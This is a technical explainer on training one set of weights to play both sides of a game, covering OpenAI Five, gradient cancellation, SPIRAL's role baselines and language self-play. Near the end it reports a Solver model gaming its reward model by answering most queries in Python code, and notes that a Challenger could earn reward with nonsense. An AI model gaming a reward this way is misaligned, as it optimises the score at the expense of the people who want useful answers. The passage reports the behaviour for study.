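*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) used one set of weights for a "CEO" and up to eight specialists it could hire. The software could have given each agent separate rewards, but the researchers trained every agent on one collective score, without estimating each agent's contribution. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Full sharing from the start can therefore work, at least for models that are already competent. OpenAI Five's heroes, by contrast, began by wandering aimlessly around the map, and a low τ helped most at that stage. Neither language-model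 system had an opposing team, so no copy lost when another gained.

### A new division of reward for the same weights

In the credit formula, a hero's own earnings have a total weight of 1 − 4τ/5, each teammate's have τ/5, and each enemy's have −1/5. When the main run began, with τ at 0.3, these weights were 0.76, 0.06 and −0.2. By the end, with τ at 1, they were 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, so a teammate's last hit counted as much as the hero's own, and an enemy's counted equally against the hero. All ten heroes could be running the same policy, so the sign of each weight depended only on which team the hero was on.

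The designers chose these numbers. The rules of Dota 2 determine which team wins, but not how much a hero should gain when its teammate kills a creep. OpenAI's researchers changed this amount during training and kept the same network. Raising τ does not itself change the network's weights, so the heroes play as before until later updates reward a different mixture of outcomes.

The researchers also kept the weights through much larger changes. They altered the game, the inputs and the size of the network more than twenty times in ten months, using methods they called "surgery" to carry over what the network had learned. When they added an input, for example, they set its connections to zero, so the enlarged network at first chose the same actions as the old one. The number of weights grew from 43 million to 159 million. OpenAI (2018) reported in August that the version then playing contained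 weights trained through six major revisions of the system.

At one stage the researchers trained the same network on four divisions of reward at once. For each game they picked τ at random from a list of four values and gave the network an input indicating which one applied. They hoped that a mixture of selfish and selfless games would lead it to explore different styles of play.

Berner and colleagues soon decided that this was not helping and fixed τ again. Their surgery methods could not easily remove the input, so it stayed in the network as 128 adjustable numbers that no longer carried any information about the game. Much later, a team member found that with all 128 set to zero, the network won about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The team could not explain why zero was special, but suggested that training had not led to this improvement because the altered network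 earned about the same reward despite winning more often.

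## What does training improve if the two rewards cancel?

In self-play, the policy gradient aims to raise the new weights' reward against the old ones. No update can raise a policy's average reward against itself, because that average is always zero in a symmetric zero-sum game. Similarly, the altered OpenAI Five network won 55% of its games against the original, although either network would win only half of its games against itself.

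### Changing one copy at a time

Let u(a, b) be the expected reward of a copy with weights a when it plays a copy with weights b. In a symmetric zero-sum game, swapping the players reverses the sign:

$$u(a,b) = -u(b,a)$$

If both copies have weights θ, this becomes u(θ, θ) = −u(θ, θ), and only zero is equal to its own negative.

An artificially simple game shows why training can still make progress. Suppose the weights are a single number, the player's skill, and u(a, b) = a − b. Two copies with a skill of 3 each expect 0. If both rise to 3.1, they still expect 0. If only the first rises to 3.1, it expects 0.1. The payoff has a slope of 1 in the first copy's skill and −1 in the second's, and changing both together adds the two slopes:

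$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,u(\theta,\theta) = \partial_1 u(\theta,\theta) + \partial_2 u(\theta,\theta) = 0$$

Here ∂₁ is the derivative with respect to the first copy's weights, with the second copy's held fixed, and ∂₂ is the reverse. The two terms sum to zero in every symmetric zero-sum game, but each is usually nonzero.

The policy gradient computes only the first kind of term. For the copy in the first seat, it multiplies that copy's reward by the change in weights that would make the copy's own moves more probable, which averages ∂₁u(θ, θ) over many games. The copy in the second seat receives the opposite reward, but that reward multiplies the change that would make the second copy's moves more probable. Because the game is symmetric, u also gives the second copy's expected reward as a function of its own weights and its opponent's, so its contribution averages ∂₁u(θ, θ) too. The two contributions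 therefore add up rather than cancel. In the skill game, each copy would gain if it alone became more skilled, so both contributions raise θ.

A count of games in rock-paper-scissors makes this concrete. Take the policy that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. In 1,000 games against itself, the average numbers are as follows, with each copy's reward credited to the option it chose:

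| Pairing | Games | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and paper | 250 | −250 | +250 | |
| Rock and scissors | 250 | +250 | | −250 |
| Paper and scissors | 125 | | −125 | +125 |
| Same option twice | 375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 0 | +125 | −125 |

Every row adds up to zero because the game is zero-sum, but the update depends on the columns, which don't have to add up to zero. Paper wins more often than it loses and scissors loses more often than it wins, so training shifts probability from scissors to paper.

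We get the same answer from each option's expected payoff against this policy. Rock averages 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. Suppose an update adds 0.4 times each option's payoff to its probability, changing the policy from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). The new policy then earns 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.05 per game against the old one. It still earns 0 against itself.

None of this requires the two players to share weights. Players with separate weights would go through the same sequence of policies if they started with the same policy and applied the same rule to exact gradients. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to train AI models to suit different users, relies on this to keep one sequence of policies instead of two. If the gradients were estimated from sampled games, chance would give two separate networks different updates, and their policies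 would gradually diverge.

The choice of derivative matters in games where both players can gain at once, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, changing both copies of the policy together usually affects the expected reward, and the effect can be the opposite of the effect of changing only one.

### How a program holds the other copy still

Both copies read the same stored weights, but a program can still take the derivative with respect to one copy's weights alone if it treats the two uses as separate variables with equal values. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, illustrate this with the function xy². If x and y are both 1, the derivative with respect to x is 1 and the derivative with respect to y is 2. A program that used one variable for both would get 3.

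Martin and Sandholm designed their method for games with infinitely many players, all of whom get their strategies from one network. Each training step copies the network's weights, s, to a second set, r. It picks a player at random and uses r to choose that player's strategy and s to choose everyone else's. It then differentiates the chosen player's reward with respect to r only and applies the resulting change to the shared weights. Martin and Sandholm note that without this separation, the weights would not change in a two-player zero-sum game, because the changes from the two players' rewards would cancel.

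The policy gradient formula makes the same separation without a second copy. The program treats the reward as a constant, even though the opponent's moves affect it, and differentiates only the probabilities of the moves made from the seat that earned it. Both seats use the new weights after the update, so the opponent is fixed only during the calculation, whereas a frozen opponent would keep its old weights for the next game as well.

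The rewards would cancel if a program mistakenly credited each copy's reward to both moves in the game. When paper beat rock, the winner's reward would add 1 to both paper and rock, and the loser's would subtract 1 from both. Every entry in the table would be zero, so the policy would never change.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar cancellation can occur in GRPO, a common method for training language models. GRPO has the model write a group of answers and gives each one a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that answer.

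In the setup that Nie and colleagues analyse, the model sees the payoff table of a zero-sum game and writes one answer that contains a strategy for each player. The program scores the answer twice, with a reward r in the role of the row player and −r in the role of the column player, and puts both scores in the same group. Suppose there are two answers, with r equal to 0.6 and −0.2. The group then has four rewards, 0.6, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.2, with an average of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. The first answer receives weights of about 1.34 and −1.34. Both multiply the same quantity, the change that would make that answer more probable, so they cancel:

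$$\frac{r}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \frac{r}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

Here y is the answer and σ the standard deviation. The second answer's weights cancel in the same way. The result is zero for every batch, whereas the derivative of u(θ, θ) is zero only as an average over games. GRPO often adds a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, which the theorem leaves out. With that term, the model's weights could still change, but the model would learn nothing about the game.

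In ordinary self-play, the two rewards' effects on the weights don't cancel because each reward applies to different outputs. In chess, each player's reward affects only that player's moves. White and Black make different moves in different positions, so the two changes to the weights differ. In rock-paper-scissors, both copies can choose the same option from the same observation, but the game is then a draw and both rewards are zero. Nie and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover separate copies of the policy or groups that treat the two roles differently.

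One study avoided this problem by using a program to calculate how exploitable a proposed pair of strategies was and giving a higher reward for a less exploitable pair, so the reward no longer cancelled. A language model with 9 billion parameters was trained on games with two or three options per player and tested on games with five. At least one of its four attempts produced a pair with low exploitability in an average of 37% of the test games, compared with 2% before training. Results from the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%, and training the model to imitate a solver's answers did better, at 61%. The method also requires a program that can compute a best response, which is easy for a small payoff table but impractical for a game like Go.

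### A randomly chosen seat

Chess is not symmetric once the players are assigned colours, and some games have more than two players. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh et al., 2020) gives a form of the shared gradient that covers these cases. The work was motivated by simulated markets, in which many merchants with different customers use one network to set their prices.

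Let Vᵢ(a, b) be the expected reward of seat i when it uses weights a and all the other seats use weights b. The random-seat payoff is the average of this over the n seats:

$$\hat V(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i(a,b)$$

It is the reward that a policy a can expect if it gets a random seat at a table where everyone else uses b. Proposition 1 of Vadori and colleagues states that the shared gradient is the derivative of this payoff with respect to its first argument:

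$$\text{shared gradient} = \partial_1 \hat V(\theta,\theta)$$

Each seat's moves, weighted by that seat's rewards, give on average the derivative of Vᵢ with respect to that seat's own policy. The shared gradient averages these derivatives over the seats, so it is the derivative of the average Vᵢ, with each Vᵢ still differentiated only with respect to its own seat's policy. A program could therefore pick one seat at random in each game, discard the other seats' records and still get the same update on average. Using every record only makes the update less noisy.

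Vadori and colleagues illustrate the idea with two people who each submit a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays White. Neither can submit a specialist in one colour, so they are really playing a larger game in which a move is the choice of a whole program. That larger game is symmetric. If w(a, b) is White's expected reward when White uses a and Black uses b, then

$$\hat V(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(a,b) - w(b,a)\big]$$

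Swapping a and b reverses the sign, as it does for u. Suppose White's expected payoff is 0.4 when both sides use the old weights. Black's is then −0.4, and the random-seat payoff is 0. Against the old weights, new weights might have an expected payoff of 0.46 as White and −0.36 as Black. They would still lose more often than they won as Black, but their random-seat payoff would be (0.46 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.05. Training reinforces this change because it improves on the old weights' result from each seat. For the same reason, a sensible baseline for White differs from one for Black.

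The same formula clarifies what team spirit did in OpenAI Five. Each hero's contribution to the shared gradient is the effect on its reward of changing its own policy while the other nine heroes' policies, including those of its four teammates, stay the same. When team spirit is 1, all five teammates have the same reward, so their contributions add up to the effect of changing the whole team's weights together against a fixed enemy team. With lower team spirit they do not, because each contribution mainly reflects the hero's own reward. This describes an idealised policy gradient, which OpenAI Five's updates only approximated.

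Training can reach a policy that Vadori and colleagues call a shared equilibrium, where the random-seat payoff stops improving. If every other seat uses this policy, a player in a randomly chosen seat cannot do better by switching to another. In rock-paper-scissors, the shared equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium policy.

In chess, a shared equilibrium policy can't offset weak play as White with strong play as Black, provided its input includes its colour and the network can represent any policy. If there were a better way to play White, a challenger could use it as White, copy the equilibrium policy as Black, and get a higher average score over the two seats. A real network has a limited number of weights, however, and changing them to improve its play as White may worsen its play as Black.

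A shared gradient of zero also shows only that no very small change to the weights helps, and a large change still might. This problem does not arise in games that a payoff table describes completely, if training can adjust the probabilities directly. In those games, a policy's payoff against a fixed opponent is a weighted average of the payoffs of its options, so a policy is an equilibrium exactly when no small shift in its probabilities would raise that payoff. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives a version of this condition with an added term that makes the equilibrium unique.

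### Beating the last version

A policy can beat its predecessor and still be easier to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the half-rock policy has an exploitability of 0.25. The updated policy (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) beats it by 0.05 on average, but plays scissors, the option that beats paper, less often. An opponent who always plays paper therefore wins an average of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 against the updated policy, which raises exploitability from 0.25 to 0.35.

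The next table continues the calculation with the same rule, which adds 0.4 times each option's payoff to its probability. From the fifth update on, the rule would make the probability of rock negative, so the calculation uses the nearest valid policy instead.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff against previous version | Payoff against first version | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
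| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.34 |

Each version beats the one before it, by a larger margin each time, but the sixth loses to the policy that training started from. A test like AlphaGo Zero's gate, which compares each new network only with the current best, would not reveal this.

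Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain when this can happen. They treat a whole network as a single move in a larger game and classify games by how the networks' results against one another fit together. In a transitive game, every network has a rating f, and its expected result is the difference between the ratings:

$$u(a,b) = f(a) - f(b)$$

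The skill game is of this kind. A network that beats its predecessor must have a higher rating, so it also does better than its predecessor against every other opponent. In such a game, self-play improves one fixed measure of strength, although the network's reward against itself does not reflect the improvement.

In a perfectly transitive game, any opponent would do for training, because subtracting a different f(b) does not change which a is best. Self-play, in which the opponent is always an equal, has an advantage in what Balduzzi and colleagues call monotonic games. In these games, the result depends on the difference in ratings through a curve that flattens at both ends, like the one assumed by the Elo system used for chess and Go. If p is the probability of winning, the slope of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 between equals and about 0.01 for a player who wins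 99% of the time. A policy that trained against a frozen beginner would soon win nearly every game, and at a 99% win rate the gradient would be about 25 times smaller than against an equal.

In a cyclic game, by contrast, every network's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others, so all of them have the same average result. Rock, paper and scissors form such a game. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between networks is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Take three players, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 0.3. Their average results against all three, counting 0 against themselves, are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and these serve as their ratings:

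| Match | Result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C against A | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The remainder is a small rock-paper-scissors game, in which A gains 0.1 on B, B gains 0.1 on C and C gains 0.1 on A. Here the differences in rating are larger than these gains, so A is the best player. If each gain were 0.5 instead, C would beat A, and none of the three would be best.

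The split depends on which players it includes. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was stronger, and would discover the cycle only after seeing scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly point out that a network that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet. A steadily rising rating during training is therefore encouraging, but the policy may still lose to a kind of opponent that the rating has never included.

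Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as an algorithm that "poses and masters a sequence of objectives". The first objective is to beat the initial weights, the next is to beat the weights that did so, and so on. Their definition covers any procedure that finds weights that beat the current ones, with or without the policy gradient. In a transitive game, all these objectives have the same solution. In a cyclic game, progress on the current objective can undo progress on an earlier one, as it did by the sixth update in the table.

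Vadori and colleagues use a looser version of transitivity to prove that self-play can reach a shared equilibrium. They assume that the game has a measure of skill, T, with an upper limit. Any policy that beats the current one by more than some margin ε must also have a higher T, by at least a fixed amount δ. If T ranges from 0 to 10 and δ is 0.1, there can be at most 100 such improvements in a row. When no policy can beat the current one by more than ε, the current policy is, by definition, a shared equilibrium to within ε.

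The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so T would have to rise at every step from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, yet end at its starting value. Even where the assumption holds, the proof requires a procedure that continues as long as any policy could beat the current one by more than ε. Gradient training improves the policy only through small changes to the weights, so it may stop before reaching the equilibrium.

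### Circling the equilibrium

The policies in the rock-paper-scissors table circle the equilibrium, favouring rock, then paper, then scissors. As long as no probability reaches zero, each update moves the policy at right angles to the line that joins it to the equilibrium. Such a step always ends slightly farther from the equilibrium than it began, and over the first four updates the distance grows from 0.20 to 0.45. With smaller steps, the policy spirals outwards more slowly, and with infinitely small steps it would stay on a circle around the equilibrium.

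*NashDreamer* (2026) tested REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, on rock-paper-scissors, starting from the equilibrium, and the policy moved away from it in all ten runs. The expected gradient at the equilibrium is zero, but in any batch of real games one option wins more often by chance, which would be enough to start the policy spiraling away. Adding a bonus for random play only slowed the movement. When both players started by always playing rock and the bonus was small, they kept playing rock. Every game was a draw, so the rewards gave no evidence that paper would be better.

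The circling follows from the assumption that made the gradient useful, which is that the opponent stays the same. Each contribution improves one copy's play against a fixed opponent, but the update then changes the opponent too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that treating other players as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen and incorrect when everyone is learning at once. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) tries to remove the assumption by giving each player an update that allows for the opponent's simultaneous update. This method converged in rock-paper-scissors, where the ordinary policy gradient diverged. In a simple soccer game, players trained with one version of it won 74% of their matches against players trained with the ordinary method. The calculation is more complicated,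 however, because it also needs the second derivatives that link the two players' weights.

Another solution is to let the policy keep circling and average the policies it passes through. The seven policies in the table average to about (0.25, 0.47, 0.28). This average has an exploitability of 0.22, lower than any of the seven, even though they do not complete a full circle.

Such averages are usually analysed through regret, the additional reward a player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout training. In self-play on a symmetric zero-sum game, the player's expected reward is zero in every round, so its regret is the total that the best fixed strategy would have won against the past policies. Scissors would have won a total of 1.54 against the seven policies in the table, or 0.22 per round, which is the exploitability of their average. If regret grows more slowly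 than the number of rounds, the exploitability of the average policy must shrink towards zero.

Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that regret grows slowly in rock-paper-scissors and in versions of it with more options and unequal stakes. They first study fictitious play, in which a player always chooses the best response to everything its opponent has done so far. When two copies follow this rule from the same start, both play rock for a while, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Their regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T. The upper bound on the average policy's exploitability therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, halving each time the number of rounds quadruples.

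The proof relies on how the players cycle through their options. Regret can increase only when the players switch to a new option, and by a limited amount each time. The more regret they have accumulated, the longer they keep each option. If the first stretch lasts about one round, the second two, the third three, and so on, then k switches take about k²/2 rounds, so the number of switches grows only as the square root of the number of rounds.

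Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that gradient descent behaves similarly from almost any starting policy if its steps are large enough. Large steps usually make learning less stable, but here they quickly push the policy to a single option and make it cycle as fictitious play does. Their paper leaves open whether every smaller fixed step size gives the same guarantee.

Even when the average policy is close to the equilibrium, the current policy can be easy to beat. In fictitious play the current policy always consists of a single option, so in ordinary rock-paper-scissors an opponent who knew it could win every game. Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP* that deep reinforcement learning normally keeps only the last network. Averaging the weights of several networks does not generally produce a network that plays the average of their policies. To play the average, a program would have to store the old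 networks and choose one at random before each game.

Several current methods try to make the last policy converge instead, by adding a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, which damps the circling. Savcı compares a fixed reference, a snapshot of the current policy taken at regular intervals, and a running average of past policies. The fixed reference leaves the final policy slightly away from the equilibrium because the penalty keeps pulling it towards the reference. The periodic snapshot avoids this and is part of the method behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego.

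The running average, which Savcı proposed, performed about as well as the snapshot when both had their best settings, but it was less likely to pull the policy back towards an outdated reference. With typical settings that gave both references the same average age, training collapsed into an exploitable policy in 10 of 40 runs with the snapshot and in none of 40 with the running average. Savcı found this advantage only in games where ordinary self-play cycles.

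## What happens when the two sides have different tasks?

In rock-paper-scissors both players have the same task, so whatever the policy learns on one side is just as useful on the other. In many other games the two sides have different tasks. In hide-and-seek one side builds shelters and the other breaks into them, and a language model may write hard questions on one side and answer them on the other. One network can learn both tasks if its input identifies its role, but every update for one role also changes the weights that the other role uses.

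### Hiders and seekers

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At every timestep after that, each hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and each seeker received the opposite. The two sides' rewards were opposed except that an agent that strayed too far from the play area received −10.

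The two sides learned different skills. After about 25 million games, the hiders were locking boxes together to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers started using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders started locking the ramps away at the edge of the area. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

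Except in one comparison, Baker and colleagues used a single set of policy weights to control every hider and every seeker. Each agent's input identified its team. When the researchers gave each agent separate weights, the agents still went through all six stages, from simple chasing to locking every box, but needed more games. Sharing weights across opposed roles therefore did no visible harm here. It is less clear that it helped, because in the comparison teammates also stopped sharing weights, and each network learned from only one agent's experience.

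A second network, the critic, predicted each agent's future reward, and this prediction served as the baseline. During training, the critic received the full state of the game, including objects the agent could not see. When the researchers restricted the critic to the agent's own view, the seekers learned to use ramps, but training progressed no further with the same amount of compute. How accurately the baseline predicts each agent's reward also matters for language models.

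### How one set of weights holds two roles

Role conditioning means including the role in the policy's input. In hide-and-seek, the input includes a team label. A language model's role usually comes from the system prompt, which is text placed before the rest of the input, such as "You are Player 0." The policy's action probabilities then depend on both the observation and the role.

A toy example shows how this works. Suppose a network computes a score for the action "approach the opponent", and a higher score makes the action more probable. The score is the sum of a weight w that both roles use and a second weight that applies to only one role:

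$$\text{score}_{\text{seeker}} = w + s, \qquad \text{score}_{\text{hider}} = w + h$$

Suppose that approaching helps the seeker and hurts the hider equally. Training on the seeker's record adds 0.1 to both w and s, and training on the hider's record subtracts 0.1 from both w and h. The changes to w cancel, so the seeker's score for approaching rises by 0.1 and the hider's falls by 0.1, as they should. Without s and h, the only changes would be the two to w, which cancel, so neither role would learn anything.

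The roles can also interfere with each other. If approaching hurts the hider three times as much as it helps the seeker, the hider's record subtracts 0.3 from w instead of 0.1. Then w falls by 0.2 and s rises by 0.1, so the seeker's score falls by 0.1 and the seeker approaches less often, even though approaching helps it. If approaching instead helped the hider three times as much as the seeker, the seeker's score would rise by 0.5 rather than the 0.2 from its own record alone, so sharing weights would speed up the seeker's learning.

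The same reasoning applies to a network with millions of weights. Let g_S be the gradient of the seeker's expected reward when only the seeker's play changes, and g_H the same for the hider. If training adds both gradients to the weights with a small step size η, the effect of the seeker's changed play on its own reward is approximately

$$\eta\,\big(\lVert g_S\rVert^2 + g_S\cdot g_H\big)$$

The first term is never negative. The second is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. The seeker's play gets worse only if the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

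Interference depends on whether the two roles require similar behavior from the network, so opposed rewards do not by themselves make the second term negative. In rock-paper-scissors, the rewards are strictly opposed, but the two seats' gradients are identical on average because both seats improve by making the same change. Two teammates with exactly the same reward can interfere if they have to respond differently to similar inputs.

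### A separate baseline for each seat

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, put one language model in both seats of three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players with private valuations trade resources. The system prompt gives the model its role. On each turn the model writes out some reasoning and then an action. The only reward comes at the end, for a win, draw or loss. The update is

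$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p\in\{0,1\}} \big(R_p - b_{G,p}\big) \sum_{t\in T_p} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p, G)\right]$$

G is the game, p is the player (0 moves first), and T_p is the set of turns on which p acted. The state s_t describes the game so far, and y_t is the player's whole response, so a win makes both the reasoning and the move more probable. This is the ordinary policy gradient with one sum for each player.

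SPIRAL's addition is the baseline b, which it keeps separately for each game and each role, making six in all. Each is a running average of past results. After every game, the program updates both players' baselines for that game:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p$$

Suppose the first mover wins 60% of games and loses the rest, so its expected reward is 0.2 and the second mover's is −0.2. If the baselines have reached these values, the players receive the following credit:

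| Result | Share of games | First mover's credit | Second mover's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover wins | 60% | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 |
| Second mover wins | 40% | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

Each seat's credit now averages zero, and an upset counts for more than an expected result. The two credits in each game still add up to zero, because the baselines are each other's negatives. SPIRAL updates the baseline just before subtracting it, which makes every credit 5% smaller, so the expected win earns 0.76. A single baseline shared by both seats would be useless, since the average reward over the two seats of a zero-sum game is always zero.

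Most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues used small open models. Training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base for 400 steps on the three games raised its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 winning game records from a larger model raised the score to only 39.7%.

### Why did the reasoning disappear?

When Liu and colleagues removed the role baselines, the model stopped reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until a response might contain little more than the word "bet". With the baselines, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The benchmark scores diverged as well:

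| | With role baselines | Without |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | rose from 40% to 47% | fell from 44% to 40% |
| Mathematics | no collapse | fell from 35% to 12% |
| Size of the gradient | steady at about 0.1 | spiked, then fell almost to zero |

The drop in mathematics came at around step 150. The paper is inconsistent about when the reasoning collapsed. One passage says it happened within 100 steps, and another says after 200.

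Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, which they think pushed the policy into a degenerate way of playing. They also say that training one model for opposing objectives can make learning unstable, which is a different explanation. If noise was the problem, the two seats' updates may have been compatible on average but too erratic to follow, whereas conflicting updates would have worked against each other even with unlimited data.

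The way baselines work suggests that noise caused the collapse. A baseline changes how much a seat's updates vary but not their average, so if the two seats' updates had conflicted on average, they would have conflicted just as much with the baselines in place. Training with the baselines worked with the same shared weights and opposed rewards, so these cannot have caused the collapse on their own.

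The size of the baselines' effect is still surprising. In the example above, the average squared credit is 1 without a baseline and 0.96 with one, a reduction of only 4%. If the first mover won 90% of games, the figure with a baseline would fall to 0.36. The noise explanation is more convincing if some of the games were very one-sided during training.

Conflict between the seats' updates may also have contributed, because if they partly cancel, noise can more easily overwhelm the weaker signal that remains. SPIRAL also limits the size of its updates and rescales them, so noise can affect their average direction, which the simple theory ignores. Training two separate networks without role baselines would be a direct test. If they also stopped reasoning, the shared weights would not be the cause. The ablation changed only the baselines, so it supports the noise explanation without ruling out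 a conflict.

### Too many games for a running average

A running average works with three games because the model plays each of them thousands of times. GameSmith has 336 variants of 29 kinds of game, and the model plays most of them only a few times during a training run. With SPIRAL's settings, a baseline that starts at zero reaches only 0.14 after three wins in a row, so for most variants a running average would stay close to zero even if one seat nearly always won.

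Li and colleagues therefore estimate each seat's expected reward from two sources. One is the average result, ȳ, of the other games in the current batch that have the same rules and size and that the policy played from the same seat. The other is a prediction, m, from a simple model fitted to earlier results on all the games, which takes the rules, the size and the seat as inputs. It can therefore make a prediction even for a variant that the policy has never played. The baseline is a weighted average of the two:

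$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\,m}{K + \kappa}$$

K is the number of other games in the batch, and κ, which Li and colleagues set to 4, sets the weight given to the prediction. Suppose the program plays a variant five times and is calculating the baseline for one of those games. If the same seat had two wins, a loss and a draw in the other four, then ȳ is 0.25. If the model predicts 0.05, the baseline is 0.15, halfway between them. If the two sources have independent errors with the same variance, averaging them halves that variance.

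The method also adjusts for the position by subtracting λV(s) before crediting a move. Here λ is a fixed weight, and V(s) is a rough value of the current position for the player about to move, from −1 to 1. If λ were 0.2, a move in a game the player won would earn 1 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.75 from a good position (V = 0.5) and 1 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.95 from a bad one (V = −0.5). Subtracting this term does not change the average update, because the program calculates V before the player moves and from information that player can see.

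Li and colleagues compared this baseline with SPIRAL's on the same games, starting from the same trained models. All four models' average benchmark scores were 0.5 to 2.2 points higher with the new baseline than with SPIRAL's. With SPIRAL's baseline, two models finished slightly below their starting scores, and scores usually peaked within the first 40 steps. The rewards were strictly opposed in every run, so this is further evidence that a poor baseline can spoil training even when the players' interests conflict just as much.

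Even a good baseline cannot help when the results stop varying. Suppose the first speaker in a negotiation game wins every time. Its baseline rises to 1, so a win earns a credit of 1 − 1 = 0. The loser's baseline falls to −1, so a loss earns a credit of −1 − (−1) = 0. Neither player learns anything more, even if a different opponent could easily beat them both. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in games played through free conversation. In one of them, rewards and game length looked healthy during training while the model's win rate against a fixed outside opponent fell.

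Wang and colleagues' remedy is to detect when results have become both steady and uniform, then raise the baseline for the common result and lower it for rare ones. In the negotiation game, a small model trained this way won 32% of its games against three commercial models, compared with 17% for one trained by SPIRAL's method. Because this baseline depends on who won, it changes the average update, deliberately rewarding unusual outcomes as well as reducing noise.

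### Setting questions and answering them

The first and second movers in tic-tac-toe have slightly different tasks. Some researchers give a language model two entirely different tasks, with one copy writing questions and the other answering them. They hope the questions will become harder as the answers improve, so that the model can keep learning without new data from people.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. A special prompt makes it the Challenger, which writes a query. The model then receives only the query and answers it as the Solver. A separate reward model scores the answer. In the zero-sum version, the Solver's reward is this score, and the Challenger's reward is the negative of the Solver's average score on that query.

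The program compares the Solver's and the Challenger's results with different averages. Suppose the Challenger writes two queries. The Solver's two answers score 0.9 and 0.7 on the first, an average of 0.8, and 0.5 and 0.1 on the second, an average of 0.3. The program subtracts each query's average from the scores of its answers, so the Solver's credits are 0.1 and −0.1 on the first query and 0.2 and −0.2 on the second. The Solver therefore loses no credit for receiving a hard query. For the Challenger, the program subtracts each query's average from the overall average of 0.55, which gives credits of −0.25 for the easy query and 0.25 for the hard one. The updates favour the Solver's better answers to each query and the Challenger's harder queries.

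A chess player can make only legal moves, but a Challenger can write anything. A meaningless string of characters would probably get a poor answer and so earn a high reward. Kuba and colleagues therefore penalise both roles for drifting from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the natural logarithm of how much more probable a text has become than under the original model. A text that had become 1,000 times more probable, for instance, would incur a penalty of about 6.9 times the chosen weight. Nonsense was very improbable under the original model, so making it common would incur a large penalty.

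This was not always enough. With one of the reward models they tried, the Solver discovered that it could score well by answering most queries in Python code, whether or not code was useful. Kuba and colleagues then had the original model rate each exchange for quality and added this rating to both roles' rewards. If V is the Solver's average score on a query and Q the average quality rating, the two rewards now add up to

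$$(V + Q) + (-V + Q) = 2Q$$

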